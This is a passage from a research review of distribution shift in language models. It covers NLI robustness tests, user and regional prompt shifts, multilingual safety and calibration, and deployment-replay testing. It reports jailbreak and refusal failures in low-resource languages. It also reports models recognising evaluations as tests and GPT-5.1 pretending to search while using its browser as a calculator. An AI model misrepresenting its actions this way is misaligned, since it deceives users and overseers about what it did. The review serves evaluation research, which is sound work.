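They fine-tuned each model on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, with three runs per setting. They removed the neutral items, so each answer was yes or no and guessing would get 50%. At several points during fine-tuning, they tested the model on held-out ID items and on seven OOD tests. The OOD tests were HANS, ANLI, PAWS, SciTail (science exam questions), RTE (general inference), WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to), and whichever of SNLI and MNLI they hadn't used for training.

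For each OOD test d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the OOD score from the ID score s, and calculated how far the model was from the prediction at each point t in training:

e(d, t) = OOD score(d, t) − f_d(s(t))

This residual works like effective robustness, except that the curve comes from one model at different points in training instead of from many models. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of tests:

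ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂))

This is called a partial correlation because it leaves out whatever the two tests share through ID performance. A positive value means that when the model does better than expected on one test, it tends to do so on the other.

The partial correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Two tests could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. The correlations didn't become stronger in larger models, and the choice of training set made no consistent difference.

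The accuracy scores alone show how much depends on the choice of test. These are for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs:

| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
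| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Conclusions about robustness can depend on the choice of test dataset. OPT 30B appears to generalise well if it is tested only on MNLI, but it does no better than guessing on PAWS. It scores 16 points higher than OLMo 2 on SciTail and 20 points lower on PAWS.

The partial correlations are weaker evidence than the accuracy scores. OPT 30B was within about three points of chance on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, so its residuals there are probably mostly noise, which can't correlate reliably with anything. Successive points in a training run also resemble each other, and there were only three runs. The correlations describe how one model changes during training, which needn't match the differences between models.

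*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion for question answering, using separate models. It ranks popular models trained on SQuAD by how much they rely on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. It measures reliance by comparing each model's accuracy on SQuAD items that a shortcut solves with its accuracy on items where the shortcut fails. It then checks whether OOD tests give the same ranking. TriviaQA scores put about 90% of model pairs in the same order, but NaturalQuestions scores did so for only about 55%, when chance would give 50%. Ordinary SQuAD scores, which involve no shift, put 85% of pairs in the same order.

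One reason is that OOD tests can contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. But this can't fully explain the results, because a model trained on TriviaQA relied on the shortcuts far more than one trained on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best test for exposing them.

A gain on one OOD test is therefore evidence of improvement on that test, and perhaps on similar ones. If a method raises a model's score on HANS, it has improved the model's handling of overlapping words. That may matter a good deal, but showing that the model is "more robust" requires several tests with different kinds of shift. Researchers should report those scores separately, because an average over the seven tests above would hide the two models' different strengths. Liu and colleagues make the same point about averages in their work on data efficiency.

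### How large a difference could be chance?

Many reported differences in robustness are only a few points, so sampling error matters. If two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ each answer n independent items, an approximate 95% interval for the gap is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

If two models score 80% and 77% on 1,000 items each, the difference is 3 ± 3.6 points, so the second model could be as good as the first.

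If both models answer the same items, a paired comparison is more precise, because an item that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the gap. Let b be the share of items that only the first model gets right, and c the share that only the second gets right. The interval is then

(b − c) ± 1.96 √( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

With b = 6% and c = 3%, the gap is still 3 points, but the interval shrinks to ±1.9 and no longer includes zero. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only total scores.

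Effective robustness has more sources of error than a plain score because the ID score is also an estimate. If model 1's scores of 85% and 74% each come from 1,000 items, its effective robustness of +4 points has an interval of roughly ±4 points, even if the line is exactly right. The SQuAD study could detect much smaller effects because each of its new test sets had about 8,000 to 10,000 questions, giving a typical score an interval of around ±0.6 points.

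These formulas assume that the items are independent. HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, and a model tends to get most items from a template right or most of them wrong, so the test is much less precise than its size suggests. The formulas also ignore random variation between training runs. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT 30B three times on 128 MNLI examples, and its accuracy on SNLI averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 14.2 points. More test items wouldn't reduce that spread, so researchers also need to repeat the training.

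### What is the ID score when nobody knows the training data?

Effective robustness requires an ID score, but a model pretrained on the web has no obvious ID test set. For a fine-tuned model, researchers usually treat held-out items from the fine-tuning data as ID. This convention is workable, but pretraining can change the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, so that fine-tuned models fall on a different line from models trained from scratch, as *Accuracy on the Line* found for wildlife photographs.

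The choice of ID test can reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on an ID test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower OOD score for it, and its actual OOD score looks high by comparison.

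They propose using an ID test for each training set and fitting a plane instead of a line:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

where x and y are a model's scores on the two ID tests. In one comparison between models trained on ImageNet and on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, this cut the apparent effective robustness of the ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. Much of the robustness that earlier papers had reported for CLIP also disappeared. But Shi and colleagues need a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build for a commercial language model.

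Even a clear result can be impossible to interpret without knowing what the models were trained on. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text, without further training, on groups of images where higher ID accuracy had gone with lower OOD accuracy for other models. For these models, accuracy on the ID images and the selected OOD images rose together. The researchers warn against taking this as robustness, because the models might have trained on both sets of images or on neither.

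Another option is to construct a familiar condition and a less familiar one. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) treated prompts filled with names and values common in pretraining text as ID, then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, in a task where the model must judge whether an item's price falls within a given range, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. This method gives a sensible reference score without access to the training data, but it relies on a guess about what the model has seen often.

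Contamination can distort effective robustness in either direction. If it raises a model's ID score, the line predicts too high an OOD score and the model looks less robust than it is. If it raises the OOD score, the model looks more robust than it is.

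## How well do models behave when users, places and times change?

Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell which users' requests are out of distribution for a model. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning open models on real requests from known dates, users and places. Their framework, LENS, then tests each model on requests from other dates, users or places.

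### Real requests, split three ways

The requests come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The users got free access in return for their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply of 479,000 conversations classified as English, and split them in three ways:

- by time, into 12 equal batches that they call months
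- by user group, according to how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent a day (eight groups)
- by region, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo

Pairing a training source with a different test source gave 64 settings for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for regions, or 192 in all. In each setting, they did the following:

1. Fine-tune a model on prompts and replies from the source, such as Tokyo.
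2. Fine-tune another copy of the same base model on data from the target, such as California. They call this model the oracle, because a developer wouldn't normally have the target's data in advance.
3. Have both models answer the same 100 new prompts from the target.
4. Have GPT-4o judge which answer is better, or call a tie.

The study fine-tuned three base models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, on each of 27 source datasets, producing 81 fine-tuned models and 57,600 comparisons. WILDS and BOSS could score models against labels, but most chat prompts have no single correct answer, so the study used a judge. It kept the test fixed and changed only the training data, as Koh and colleagues recommend.

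### How far apart are two collections of prompts?

Seegmiller and Preum also measured the size of each shift, mainly with MAUVE, a measure originally designed to compare machine-written text with human text. It converts every prompt into a vector and groups similar vectors into clusters. P and Q are then the shares of each collection that fall in each cluster. MAUVE compares both with a mixture of the two,

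R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σ p ln(p / r), which is zero if P and R are identical and grows as they diverge. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

( e^(−5 KL(Q‖R)), e^(−5 KL(P‖R)) )

trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it. (The 5 is the usual scaling constant.) Identical collections score 1, and collections with no cluster in common score almost 0.

Suppose there are only two clusters, stories and code. If half the prompts in one collection and 90% in the other ask for stories, MAUVE is about 0.67. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other, so the averages in this table reflect real differences:

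| What changed | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied | Share of untied comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% |

Regions were also furthest apart on two other measures, one based on overlapping sequences of words and the other on how typical the new prompts are of the old collection. A third measure, perplexity, reflects how improbable the new prompts are under the fine-tuned model. It stayed close to its value for random samples, perhaps because pretraining had already exposed the models to most kinds of text.

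### What a 73% loss rate means

The study's main result is an average loss rate of 73%, meaning that the oracle won 73% of comparisons, not that quality fell by 73%. Two equally good models would each win half of the untied comparisons, so the models tested on later months, which lost 54% of them, did only slightly worse than their oracles. Even a 99% loss rate doesn't show how much worse the answers were, because a judge may prefer one answer only slightly.

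The time settings are a mild test. For prompts from month 5, the oracle was trained on months 0 to 5 and the older model on, for example, months 0 to 2, so half of the oracle's data came from the same months as the older model's and only a sixth came from month 5. As the gap between training and test grew, the prompts differed more and the older model tended to lose more often.

The figures for users and regions are surprisingly lopsided for pairs of models with the same base and similar amounts of fine-tuning. Seegmiller and Preum tested every pair in both directions, so better training data in some regions can't explain the gap. A few heavy users may partly explain it. Two of the sampled Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports. If one person wrote many of a region's prompts, the oracle trained on some of that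 person's prompts and then answered others. Splitting the data so that no user appears in both the oracle's training set and the test set would show how much this matters.

MAUVE doesn't predict losses well across different kinds of shift. By MAUVE, user groups were more similar to each other than months were, yet models lost about twice as often when the user group changed as when the month did. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its comparisons on prompts from California, where MAUVE was 0.54. The time settings had the same average MAUVE, but their loss rate was 44%.

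These results come from one collection, one judge and fairly small models, each fine-tuned on a narrow slice of users. The loss rates are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' requests and then expands. They don't predict how a model like ChatGPT would do, because commercial developers can train on requests from many places at once.

### Do refusals carry over to other languages?

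A model can give good answers in a new setting and still behave badly there, for example by helping with a crime that it would refuse to help with in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports joint tests by government AI safety institutes and partner bodies of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. People checked the answers in each language. The share of acceptable answers was generally a little lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English share, and the models did worst on jailbreaks.

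Other studies found far larger drops in African languages. *LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates for matched harmful prompts fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in four West African languages. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and three open models never refused a Yoruba prompt. The studies used different models, prompts and measures, so language may not explain the whole difference between their results and the institutes'.

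Many models can now search the web, so they can refuse a harmful request either before or after fetching a page. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, studied these two decisions separately. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help, and changed only the language of the request. On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of those in six other languages.

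Nawal and colleagues also tried harmless requests, to check whether models use tools more readily in other languages regardless of harm. Four commercial models fetched the page for about 95% of these requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, they fetched it 39% of the time in English and 73% in Igbo, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo. Mistranslation explains little of the increase, most of which remained when the researchers kept only the Igbo translations that passed their strictest check.

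The two failures compound. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21% of the English requests, and 44% of its answers after fetching were harmful, so about 9% of all English requests ended in a harmful answer. In Igbo, the rates were 77% and 80%, so about 62% of requests ended in a harmful answer.

### A refusal or a failure to understand?

The smallest models in that study, with 3 to 14 billion weights, fetched more pages in other languages but then gave fewer harmful answers. This wasn't a sign of good conduct, because the models often failed to answer properly rather than refusing. When Nawal and colleagues had four of these models answer in Chinese or Hindi, an automated audit classed only 40% of the harmless answers as real refusals. In another 52%, the model cited language difficulties, misunderstood the request or wrote something unusable.

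*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with prompts about local situations in ten African languages. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests only because they weren't good enough at the language, so their apparent safety may disappear as they improve at it.

A safety test in a new language also needs harmless requests of similar difficulty. A model that refuses the harmful requests and helps with the harmless ones is probably making the right distinction. If it helps with neither, its low rate of harm is weak evidence that its safeguards work.

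### Dialects of English

A change of dialect can also lower a model's accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in several varieties of English. On questions a model had answered correctly in standard American English, accuracy in Singaporean and African American English was 5 to 16 points lower on BoolQ and 7 to 20 points lower on MMLU.

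These drops overstate the effect of dialect. Some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, and a model would get some of those questions wrong after any rewording. A second standard-English version of each question would give a fairer baseline. The drops across all questions don't have this bias, and they were smaller.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that models almost never refused instructions written in dialect, but refused more often when users stated their identity outright.

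### Does a model know when it is out of its depth?

A model that can't answer a question should at least give it a low confidence. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the questions to which it gives an 80% chance. They usually sort answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin b) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

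If a model says 80% every time and is right 60% of the time, its error is 0.20.

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate, before trying each question, how likely they were to answer it correctly. One set of questions was English trivia, and another was the same trivia in Marathi, an Indian language. Marathi speakers wrote the third set, which had 201 questions from local news.

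| Error before answering | English trivia | Same trivia in Marathi | Local Marathi questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

Changing the language worsened results much less than changing the subject did. But Kale acknowledges that the local questions also differ in other ways. One asks which city a regional party leader was touring in 2023. A politician may tour many cities in a year, and an English question about a minor politician's travels might produce errors just as large.

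Asking for confidence after the answer lowered the errors on local questions to 0.287 and 0.255. Some of the miscalibration may come from fine-tuning. According to *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), training models to follow instructions can make them more confident in languages with little data without making them more accurate.

### Medical questions in 15 languages

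Misplaced confidence is especially dangerous in fields like medicine. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 medical items in 15 languages, based mostly on professionally translated pages from the US National Library of Medicine.

To measure honesty, researchers told models to reply "unsure" when they didn't know the answer, then counted how often the models did so instead of answering wrongly. Phi-4-mini, a small model, scored 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only from 91% to 84%. A model that always replied "unsure" would get full marks, so the score has to be read alongside accuracy.

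Another test applied the idea of a dated benchmark by using names of drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Models were supposed to decline to answer if they didn't know the drug. GPT-4o mini declined at least 94% of the time in every group of languages. MMed-Llama, a medical model, declined only 29% of the time in languages with plenty of data, such as English and Chinese, and about half the time in the others.

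Ghosh and colleagues conclude that models do best in languages with a lot of data and worst in those with little, but this isn't true of every test. Seven of the 13 models declined to answer about unknown drugs more often in the four languages with the least data than in the eight with the most. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, also resisted 70% of jailbreaks in the languages with the least data and 45% in those with the most, quite possibly because it didn't understand the jailbreaks in the former.

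### Customer service in Thai

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English test of agents that book flights or handle returns to Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. The agent has to follow a company's rules while talking to a customer played by another model. It uses tools to look up and change records, and has to leave the database in the correct final state. The researchers translated one part of the setting at a time.

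| What they translated | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all English) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, company rules and records | 51% |

The third row averages two agents and the other rows average three, so the steps aren't exactly comparable. When everything was translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. A developer who tested with only the conversation translated would have missed most of the drop in success.

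In an analysis of one agent, GPT-5-mini, the share of test runs with a critical error rose from 38% in English to as much as 52% in fully translated Thai. Its most common mistakes were skipping a required action, breaking a company rule and misreading what the customer wanted. Malformed tool calls were much rarer.

Some of the loss may be due to the simulated customers rather than the agents, because the customers also made more critical errors in other languages (23% to 31%, compared with 21% in English). Bad translations probably contributed less, since native speakers found only four major problems in about 1,000 passages. Nguyen and colleagues also found that success in English predicted average success in other languages fairly well, but predicted less well whether an agent would succeed three times in a row.

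### Replaying real conversations before a release

All these tests required researchers to decide in advance which change to study. A developer with millions of users can sample what they actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and cut each off after one of the user's messages.
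2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have another model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use fixed grading instructions to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared the method, which replays conversations, with a fixed set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

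Replaying also exposes unexpected faults. GPT-5.1 developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, which OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. They found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. This is only one case, though, and the fault was fairly common by the study's standards.

The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the set-up that produced the simulated replies and the one ChatGPT runs on. They suspect that the main cause was a different process for generating replies, which they have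 since fixed. They estimate that without these differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

A test is a shift from ordinary use if the model can recognise it as a test. GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and flagged 99% to 100% of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, so good behaviour on replayed conversations is better evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

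### The limits of live data

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can replay. OpenAI's sample included only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. It left out business customers, temporary chats and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files. People may well ask different things in temporary chats, so the measured rates might not apply to those chats.

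Outsiders have no access to recent private data, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 WildChat conversations per model, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons. This result is useful given that the prompts were two years older than the models, but it comes from OpenAI's models and users, and other companies' may differ.

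Detecting rare harms requires very large samples. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million. Developers can oversample risky conversations and correct for it afterwards, but only if they know which ones are risky. The model must also generate a new reply for each conversation, and grading that reply takes further computation. Testing agents takes more work because someone has to simulate their tools. Even LENS, which used small models, took about 1,200 hours on a high-end graphics chip.

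The lack of correct answers is a harder problem to solve. Nobody has labelled the conversations, so another model has to judge the replies, and its mistakes matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose 2 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, and the grader catches both but also flags 1 in 1,000 honest replies. It will flag about 102 replies, 100 of them false alarms. Using the same grader before and after release makes the two rates easier to compare, but both could be 50 times too high. People can check the flagged replies, but finding deceptive ones the grader missed would mean reading a large sample of the rest.

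## Does learning from less data make a model more robust?

There is a simple argument that a model which learns a task from fewer labelled examples will also be more robust:

1. A model that trains on fewer examples from a dataset is exposed to fewer of that dataset's quirks.
2. Less exposure to the quirks makes the model rely on them less.
3. Of two models with the same ID accuracy, the one that relies less on the quirks does better on other data.

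If the argument were right, developers could improve data efficiency and robustness with the same methods, and they could get some idea of a model's robustness from its learning curve without any OOD tests.

### Where the idea came from

The first evidence came from image classification. CLIP learned from captioned pictures and could sort photographs into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that further training on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average robustness. The paper suggests that minimising the training data a model gets from the test's own distribution leads to high effective robustness.

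Avoiding labelled examples isn't enough to make a model robust, though. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) examined CLIP models pretrained on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet's photographs with captions. These models had no effective robustness even when used zero-shot, so the original CLIP's robustness must have depended on its pretraining data too.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, found a similar pattern in language. They tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question-answering datasets. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD mostly followed the same trend between SQuAD score and score on the other datasets, whatever their design or size. Models that worked from an instruction or from examples in the prompt (in-context learning) had more effective robustness, meaning they did better on the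 other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context model by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. GPT models fine-tuned on 1,024 examples had less effective robustness than those fine-tuned on 16.

One of their results shows that the number of examples can't fully explain the extra robustness. Developers can fine-tune a model to answer questions by adding an output layer that marks where in the passage the answer starts and ends, or by training the model to write the answer using its existing weights. With few examples, training the model to write the answer gave extra robustness, but adding an output layer gave none.

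### One change at a time

Liu and colleagues tested the argument directly on NLI, sentiment classification and question answering. They used 14 datasets, plus HANS as a diagnostic test, and tried three changes that could make a model more data-efficient:

- **Prompt-based fine-tuning.** BERT learns to fill a blank after a review, as in "It was ___", with a word such as "great" or "terrible". In standard fine-tuning it would get a new output layer instead.
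- **A larger model.** They compared five sizes of BERT, with 2 to 24 layers.
- **More pretraining data.** They compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens.

One study compared models at equal in-distribution (ID) accuracy by interpolating between training runs on samples of different sizes. Suppose a model scores 78% ID and 66% out-of-distribution (OOD) after training on 200 examples, and 82% and 70% after 400. Interpolation then gives an estimate that the model would need 300 examples to reach 80% ID accuracy, and would score 68% OOD at that point. A second model that reaches 80% ID with 150 examples and also scores 68% OOD is twice as data-efficient but no more robust.

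| Change | More data-efficient? | More robust on average? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning (NLI and sentiment only) | Yes, up to about 1,000 examples in NLI and 130 in sentiment | Yes, up to the same limits |
| Larger model | Yes, in all three tasks | Only in sentiment |
| More pretraining data | Yes, in all three tasks | In NLI and sentiment, but not in question answering |

Average robustness rose in five of the eight combinations of change and task, and stayed nearly the same in the other three. Data efficiency and robustness therefore often improved together, but better data efficiency did not guarantee better robustness.

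Results on individual datasets were less consistent. Prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI made BERT more data-efficient without making it more robust on SNLI. More pretraining data didn't help question answering on average, but it did help on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions.

The zero-shot results are the hardest to reconcile with the argument. By that argument, a model given no labelled examples should benefit most, yet zero-shot models did no better on OOD data than the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning predicted, and sometimes worse. Awadalla and colleagues had found that zero-shot models for question answering performed well above the trend for standard fine-tuning, but that trend may be easier to beat.

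### Short sentences and long reviews

In one case, a more data-efficient model was less robust. Liu and colleagues trained BERT models of different sizes on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them out of distribution on IMDb, whose reviews are whole paragraphs. Larger models scored higher on SST-2 but not on IMDb, because they were no better at handling longer text, so their effective robustness fell.

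The larger model does about as well on long reviews and better on short ones, so a developer would lose nothing by choosing it. But the case is a good counterexample to the third step of the argument. The difficulty with IMDb is the length of its reviews, so a model could ignore every quirk of SST-2's wording and still struggle with them.

### How few examples does it take to learn a shortcut?

The first two steps work for rare quirks, which a small sample will probably leave out, but they are much weaker for shortcuts that work throughout a dataset. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa-large on small samples of MNLI and tested it on HANS. As the training set grew from no examples to 512 per label, the model's score rose from 51.1% to 84.3% on MNLI but fell from 62.6% to 54.8% on HANS. Its median accuracy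 on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap is misleading dropped below 10%.

That is 1,536 examples, or 0.4% of MNLI's training set. A random sample of that size would include only about nine pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, and about one of those nine would contradict the shortcut. The model presumably also learned from the many pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

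The damage grew with the number of examples, as the argument predicts. But a developer could avoid it only by stopping while the model was still bad at MNLI. Cutting the training set by more than 99% saved a great deal of labelling, but the model still learned the shortcut.

Utama and colleagues had more success when they penalized moving the weights far from their pretrained values. With the same number of examples, accuracy rose to 60.2% on HANS and fell slightly to 82.7% on MNLI. Robustness can therefore depend as much on how training changes the weights as on how many examples it uses.

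### Larger models, equal terms

These models are small and old. RoBERTa-large has about 350 million weights, and most of the BERT models that Liu and colleagues used are smaller. Researchers studying larger models have mostly asked a related question, which is whether a model is more robust when it learns from examples in its prompt or when it is fine-tuned on them.

Early comparisons favoured prompting over fine-tuning, but some compared a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned models about 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same models, seven sizes of OPT from 125 million to 30 billion weights. They gave each model 16 examples from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, and tested it on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They repeated this with ten different samples.

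At 6.7 and 13 billion weights, the fine-tuned models averaged 8 to 12 points higher on HANS than the same models with the examples in the prompt. At 30 billion, the two methods were about level. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is also better at 30 billion, but that seems to rest on runs where they used HANS itself to choose the best point in training. They show that 50 HANS examples would be enough for this choice, but under the strict rule for few-shot learning, those 50 also count toward the total, and they outnumber the 16 used for training.

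As the training set grew to 128 examples, the smallest models improved only on ID data, while larger ones also improved on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the conflict with the RoBERTa results to model size, but the number of examples could also explain it, since 128 is far fewer than 1,536. The higher HANS scores don't establish that effective robustness increased, because ID accuracy rose at the same time. HANS is also only one test, and Boglioni and colleagues found that doing better than expected on one OOD test is a poor predictor of doing so on another.

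Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, used a much wider range of tests. They trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation, using training sets that ranged from a handful of examples to a full dataset. They then tested the models on 19 other datasets for NLI, fact-checking and spotting errors in summaries. Small training sets gave roughly the same OOD scores as full ones, though OLMo improved almost steadily with more examples and did best with a full dataset. T5's scores hardly changed, perhaps because it had already trained on several NLI datasets. Yang and colleagues didn't compare models at equal ID accuracy, but their results are at odds with a general rule that more task data makes a model worse elsewhere.

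### Ten thousand examples for a commercial model

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) got a different result with commercial models. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples and compared them with older models fine-tuned on all of SNLI.

| Model | Fine-tuning examples | SNLI (ID) | Harder OOD tests | Easier OOD tests |
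|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | All of SNLI | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning made both commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, better on SNLI and worse on the harder tests. The drop for GPT-4o-mini is probably exaggerated, because Stacey and colleagues classed a test as harder if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it. Choosing the tests this way is less likely to explain Gemini's drop of 11 points.

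The table also allows a comparison at nearly equal ID accuracy, in which the more data-efficient models are far more robust. RoBERTa-large and the two fine-tuned commercial models all score about 92.5% on SNLI, but the commercial models used less than 2% of the data and score 17 and 23 points higher on the harder tests.

But the commercial models differ from RoBERTa in almost everything, including pretraining data and instruction tuning. Some of the harder tests, such as ANLI, had been public for years, so contamination may also have raised the commercial models' scores. Better pretraining could easily make a model both more data-efficient and more robust without either property causing the other.

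Stacey and colleagues also found that the choice of examples matters. They kept the training set at 10,000 examples and replaced up to 15% of it. More complex SNLI examples improved results on the harder tests, and complex examples written by a language model improved results on both groups of tests.

### What a fine-tuned model can't turn around

Other recent comparisons use invented material, which rules out contamination. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then tested whether it would accept that glon are less dangerous than femp. The model did better with the facts in its prompt. On a set of facts about fictional celebrities, it got nearly all of the reversed questions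 right with the facts in its prompt and almost none after fine-tuning.

The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Neither method did well on some questions that required longer chains of inference. Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by having the model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, then adding these to the fine-tuning data. The model generalised better after training on *more* text, though the extra text contained no new facts from outside.

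Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented languages whose strings of digits or letters follow fixed rules. They showed between 1 and 1,024 valid strings to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. A model did well if it assigned valid strings a higher probability than strings with one small error. For most models, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on the language they had learned. On versions of the language with one to five altered rules, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when one rule was altered.

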